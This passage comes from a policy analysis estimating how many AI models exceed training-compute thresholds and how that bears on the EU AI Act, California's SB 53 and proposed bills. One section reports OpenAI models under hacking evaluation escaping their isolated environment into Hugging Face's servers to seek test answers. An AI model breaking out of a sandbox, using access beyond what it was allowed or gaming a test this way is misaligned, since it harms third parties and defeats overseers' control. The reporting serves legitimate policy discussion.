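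Single data centres were also large enough. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since xAI opened Colossus in August 2024, which is about a sevenfold increase over 20 months. If the largest training run had kept pace, a model trained in the spring of 2026 would have used around 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

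### Where the compute went instead

Anthropic is the clearest example of how far spending and model size have diverged. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

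A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so Anthropic's spending in that quarter would have paid for around seventy. If the compute for each model had grown in line with spending, it would have risen from 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 to about 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP for a successor two years later. Most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than a fifth of that.

Published data for 2026 don't allow a direct test of the 40% of AI compute that Kumar and Manning assigned to training released models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) lists compute allocation as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6%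 of the company's compute for AI research and development, and AI-led research took about 12%.

Those two shares classify compute by the purpose of the work and by who directed it, so neither shows how much went into the final training of a model that Anthropic released. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending has a similar limit, because it separates research and development from other compute but groups experiments with final training runs.

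There is a good reason to think that experiments took a growing share. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI itself accounted for 80% of the increase. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's part below 50%, because a company whose researchers get faster also needs more compute to test their ideas. He uses a simple model:

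rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour while compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.46, compared with a factor of 2 if research compute also doubles. A company in this position has a strong incentive to give new chips to its researchers, whose experiments may then produce training methods that reduce the compute the next model needs.

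Nesov's figures show how such gains can lower the count of models above 10^26 FLOP. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods available later in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. Anthropic could then train an equally good model with about 10^26 FLOP, and any further improvement would put it below the threshold.

According to Nesov, Anthropic has also voluntarily delayed a new pre-training run until January 2027. He guesses that the run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Neither forecast accounted for a developer choosing to delay a run it was able to do.

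## What the counts mean for laws with a fixed compute line

Whether the EU AI Act covers a model depends on where a company offers it, what it can do, when it came out and who modified it, as well as its training compute. Even an exact count of the models above 10^25 FLOP would therefore not show how many the Act covers. By late 2026, people disagreed about whether the fixed lines cover too many models or too few. The 2025 forecasts implied that regulators would soon have hundreds of models to deal with, while Anthropic wanted a line at one-tenth of California's.

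### The lines in force

The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose a systemic risk, whatever the size of the developer. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold that pose a systemic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts this power to designate models with the high fixed thresholds common in US bills.

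California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, every developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report and report safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular risk assessments. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California Assembly briefing for legislators, simplifies the law slightly by giving its scope as models above 10^26 operations from developers above that revenue threshold.

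New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws requiring transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, after amendments that brought it close to SB 53, uses the same two figures and takes effect in January 2027.

Regulators should know more about the number of covered models than outsiders do. The EU Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 condition, or of knowing that it will, and requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. In California, the Assembly's briefing gives no number of covered models or developers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reported. Three months later, *Trust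 but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed which companies the law should cover among the choices California faces in implementing it.

### Why a law covers a different number of models

The EU Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Meta never released one of them, Llama 4 Behemoth, and five more came from Chinese developers or Aramco, which may not have offered them in Europe. Without those six, the total is 27. But under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above 10^26 FLOP, so even a model that nobody outside the company has seen can bring it under the law.

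The Act's restriction to general-purpose models excludes very few models on the list. The Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. That covers all the language and video models on the list. A model that only forecasts the weather or plays chess would be outside the Act at any size, but the list has none.

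Release dates matter much more for now. The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released earlier into compliance. If they withdraw one of those models before then, it will never have to comply. The later deadline applies to every released model on the mid-2025 list. If the worldwide total is now between 58 and 77, developers have added 25 to 44 models since the list ended. Excluding July 2025 releases and models not offered in Europe, the systemic-risk duties probably apply to 20 to 40 models today.

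Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that its own developer modifies after the large pre-training run still counts as the same model, much as under Epoch AI's usual rule. Another company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or $18 million of computing at mid-2025 prices. If the company can't find or estimate the original training compute of a systemic-risk model, the threshold is instead a third of the legal line, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Very few of the variants that people upload to Hugging Face use anywhere near either amount.

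SB 53 has no such fraction. It adds the compute of later modifications to that of the original model, so on a literal reading, a company that lightly fine-tunes an open model above 10^26 FLOP could become a frontier developer. The California Legislature's earlier *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would eventually have covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning passed a compute threshold set by a state agency and cost more than $10 million.

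### Too many models, or too few

The worry that a fixed compute line will cover too many models for regulators to examine comes from forecasts made in 2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, five times the mid-2025 count. Epoch AI's median scenario had 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. An agency that had to examine all of them would need far more staff than it had in 2025.

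These totals overstate the strain, though, because they are cumulative. In the simplified version of Kumar and Manning's method, the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP each year roughly doubles, from 22 in 2025 to 47 in 2028. Much of the work also depends on the number of companies, because one safety framework can cover all of a company's models. Twelve developers had trained the thirty-three models on the mid-2025 list.

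By the end of 2026, the more pressing problem for laws that use 10^26 seemed to be that the line missed some leading models. The number of models above it had probably fallen short of both forecasts, and McCandlish had disclosed that most of the year's Claude models were below it, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic could still be covered as a company if one of its models passed 10^26. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models above the line, so a leading model below it can be released without one.

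This gap is likely to widen because the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling. The estimates that Epoch AI cited put the gain from better algorithms at 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. At 3 times a year, a model as good as one that took 10^26 FLOP can be trained with 10^25 FLOP about two years later:

ln(10) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years

At the low end of the range, it takes 3.9 years before developers can match a model with a tenth of the compute, and at the high end it takes 1.4 years. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, so on the middle figure, developers would be able to match a 10^26 FLOP model of its generation with a tenth of the compute in spring 2027.

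Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a compute line.

California published a review of its AI safety laws on 18 November 2026. The recommendations listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would leave the 10^26 line unchanged. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training as well as before release. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

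If "all AI companies" is meant literally, the compute line would no longer determine who must meet the baseline. It could still determine who faces the heavier duties, since independent testing at every stage would be demanding for a small firm. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

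### Whether compute explains the Hugging Face gap

The announcement of the review cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments. The best known is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off. The models broke out of an isolated system and into Hugging Face's servers to look for the test's answers. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state.

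The public explanations for why the attack did not have to be reported concern the type of incident, not the high compute line. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, by which he meant the threshold of harm. According to KQED, a developer has to report an incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The Assembly's briefing puts the financial threshold at more than $1 billion in damages.

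OpenAI is almost certainly a covered developer in any case, since GPT-4.5 very probably passed 10^26 FLOP and the company's revenue is far above $500 million. Neither model KQED describes has a public compute estimate, so one or both might be below the line. But a lower line would not have made the attack reportable, because the harm test and the evaluation exclusion would have stayed the same.

OpenAI addressed this problem more directly when it asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. It also asked the state to make developers monitor these models for attempts to bypass another organisation's security and access its confidential data (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

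### How many models each remedy would cover

The table estimates how many models each of the main proposals would cover at the end of 2026. The figures are rough and worldwide, ignoring limits on where a law applies. Where possible, a base model and its post-trained versions count as one model.

| Rule | Models so far | New models in 2026 | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, any developer | 58–77 | 17–29 | At least 12 |
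| Above 10^26 FLOP, any developer | 7–20 | 4–15 | 3–6 |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, large developers only | About 45–65 | 16–27 | 5–8 |
| Above a tenth of the largest run | 7–20, or slightly more | A few more than at 10^26 | 3–6 |

In *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, The Next Web expects Anthropic's proposal to cover five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. The third row is based on these five, which trained 23 of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list and 11 of the 12 from the first half of 2025. The estimate assumes that they kept that 11-in-12 share afterwards.

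The count of five companies that meet the proposed tests is probably too low. Nvidia, ByteDance and Huawei have each trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and almost certainly spend enough on AI research to qualify, which brings the count to eight. However, a US law may not be able to reach ByteDance and Huawei, which are Chinese. Nvidia may qualify only if a model from 2024 still counts, because its newest large model seems to have taken less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

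### Raising the line

If the EU raised its line from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the law would cover about a fifth as many models and perhaps a third as many developers. That would help a small agency concentrate on the largest models and would exempt developers whose models are well behind the leaders.

The case for raising the line was stronger in 2025, when the best models seemed likely to keep getting larger. A higher line would now remove some frontier models from the presumption along with the weak ones, and the Commission would have to designate those frontier models one by one. A line at 10^27 FLOP might cover no models, since even GPT-6 Astra may not have passed it.

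### Lowering the line for large developers

Anthropic proposed a lower line in June 2026. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

A 10^25 line would cover only a few more companies than the 10^26 line, but several times as many models. Most companies that can afford to train at 10^26 already meet the size test, so the lower line would mainly bring in more of their models. Some duties would also apply to models below 10^25, since the twice-yearly risk report would cover every model that a developer offers to outsiders.

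David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has attacked the 10^25 FLOP threshold twice. In October he wrote that a draft bill from Anthropic that uses this threshold "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November he argued that the threshold would burden small developers and favour rich ones, and estimated that it was about 100 times below the compute used to train the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

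The factor of 100 is about right for the largest model, since the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 90 times the proposed line. It is much too high for most of the 2026 Claude models, which are below ten times 10^25 FLOP and may not pass 10^25 at all. The bill would not affect small developers if it keeps the size test from June, because they would fail that test however much compute they used.

Sacks has a better point about the word "eventually". A run of 10^25 FLOP may cost only about $4 million by the end of 2028. A software company far from the frontier, with $500 million in AI revenue, could then come under the rules by training one fairly cheap model for its own product. The annual review is meant to address this, but it will work only if the agency is willing to raise the line again.

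Some critics think the bill requires too little of the companies it covers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the leaked draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and argues that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than now. Moving the compute line would not address that objection.

Anthropic's definition of a reportable incident is also close to SB 53's. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model doesn't count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Under that definition, a law with a 10^25 FLOP threshold might well not have covered the Hugging Face attack either.

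### A line that moves with the largest run

A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of models covered each year fairly steady. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. In late 2026, a threshold at a tenth of the estimated compute for GPT-6 Astra would have been around 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would have covered roughly the same models as a fixed threshold of 10^26.

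Earlier in the year the line would have been lower, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, because the largest estimate before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra was 5 × 10^26, for Grok 4. Nesov's revised guess for the Claude Opus 4 series is 7.3 × 10^25. If he is right, a new Opus model would have been covered early in the year and exempt by the end of it, because a competitor had trained something larger. Its developer couldn't have predicted this change, and might not have been able to work out the new line, since OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute.

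The choice between a fixed and a moving compute line depends on the law's purpose. A line that rises with the largest training run suits a law meant to monitor whoever is furthest ahead. It doesn't suit a law meant to control models that can help someone build a biological weapon, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when another company trains a bigger one. That law's line should fall as algorithms improve, since reaching a dangerous capability will take less compute.

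A government can also change a fixed line after the law passes. The Commission can change the EU's figure without a new act of parliament. California's legislature removed the power to adjust SB 53's scope by regulation before passing the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and an agency now only recommends changes each year. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law "lacks updateability". California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could fix an outdated number fairly quickly. Congress is much slower, so the same drafting would be riskier in a federal law.

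### Company size and capability

Company size is the easiest to check, because revenue appears in a firm's accounts, but it is a poor measure of danger. Inflection AI was a start-up when it trained the third publicly known model above 10^25 FLOP, and it almost certainly had far less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover a well-funded lab with few customers, but not a company as small as Inflection AI was.

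Revenue thresholds are also negotiable. SB 53's sponsors raised its threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition. A discussion draft in the US House of Representatives would cover frontier model developers with at least $50 million in revenue and put those above $500 million in a separate class, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

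A capability test would target the danger directly. It could cover strong models below 10^25 FLOP, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Magic model that matched its base version. Training compute counts can't show how many models such a test would cover. That number would depend on the threshold regulators set, and would rise each year as more developers reached that threshold.

A capability threshold requires someone to run tests, which can happen only once there is a model to test. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so a compute line gives a regulator earlier warning. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, but concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. The EU's arrangement is a workable compromise in the meantime. Models above the compute line get attention automatically, and the Commission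 can add a smaller model when there is evidence that it is dangerous. Finding that evidence requires someone to test models below the line.
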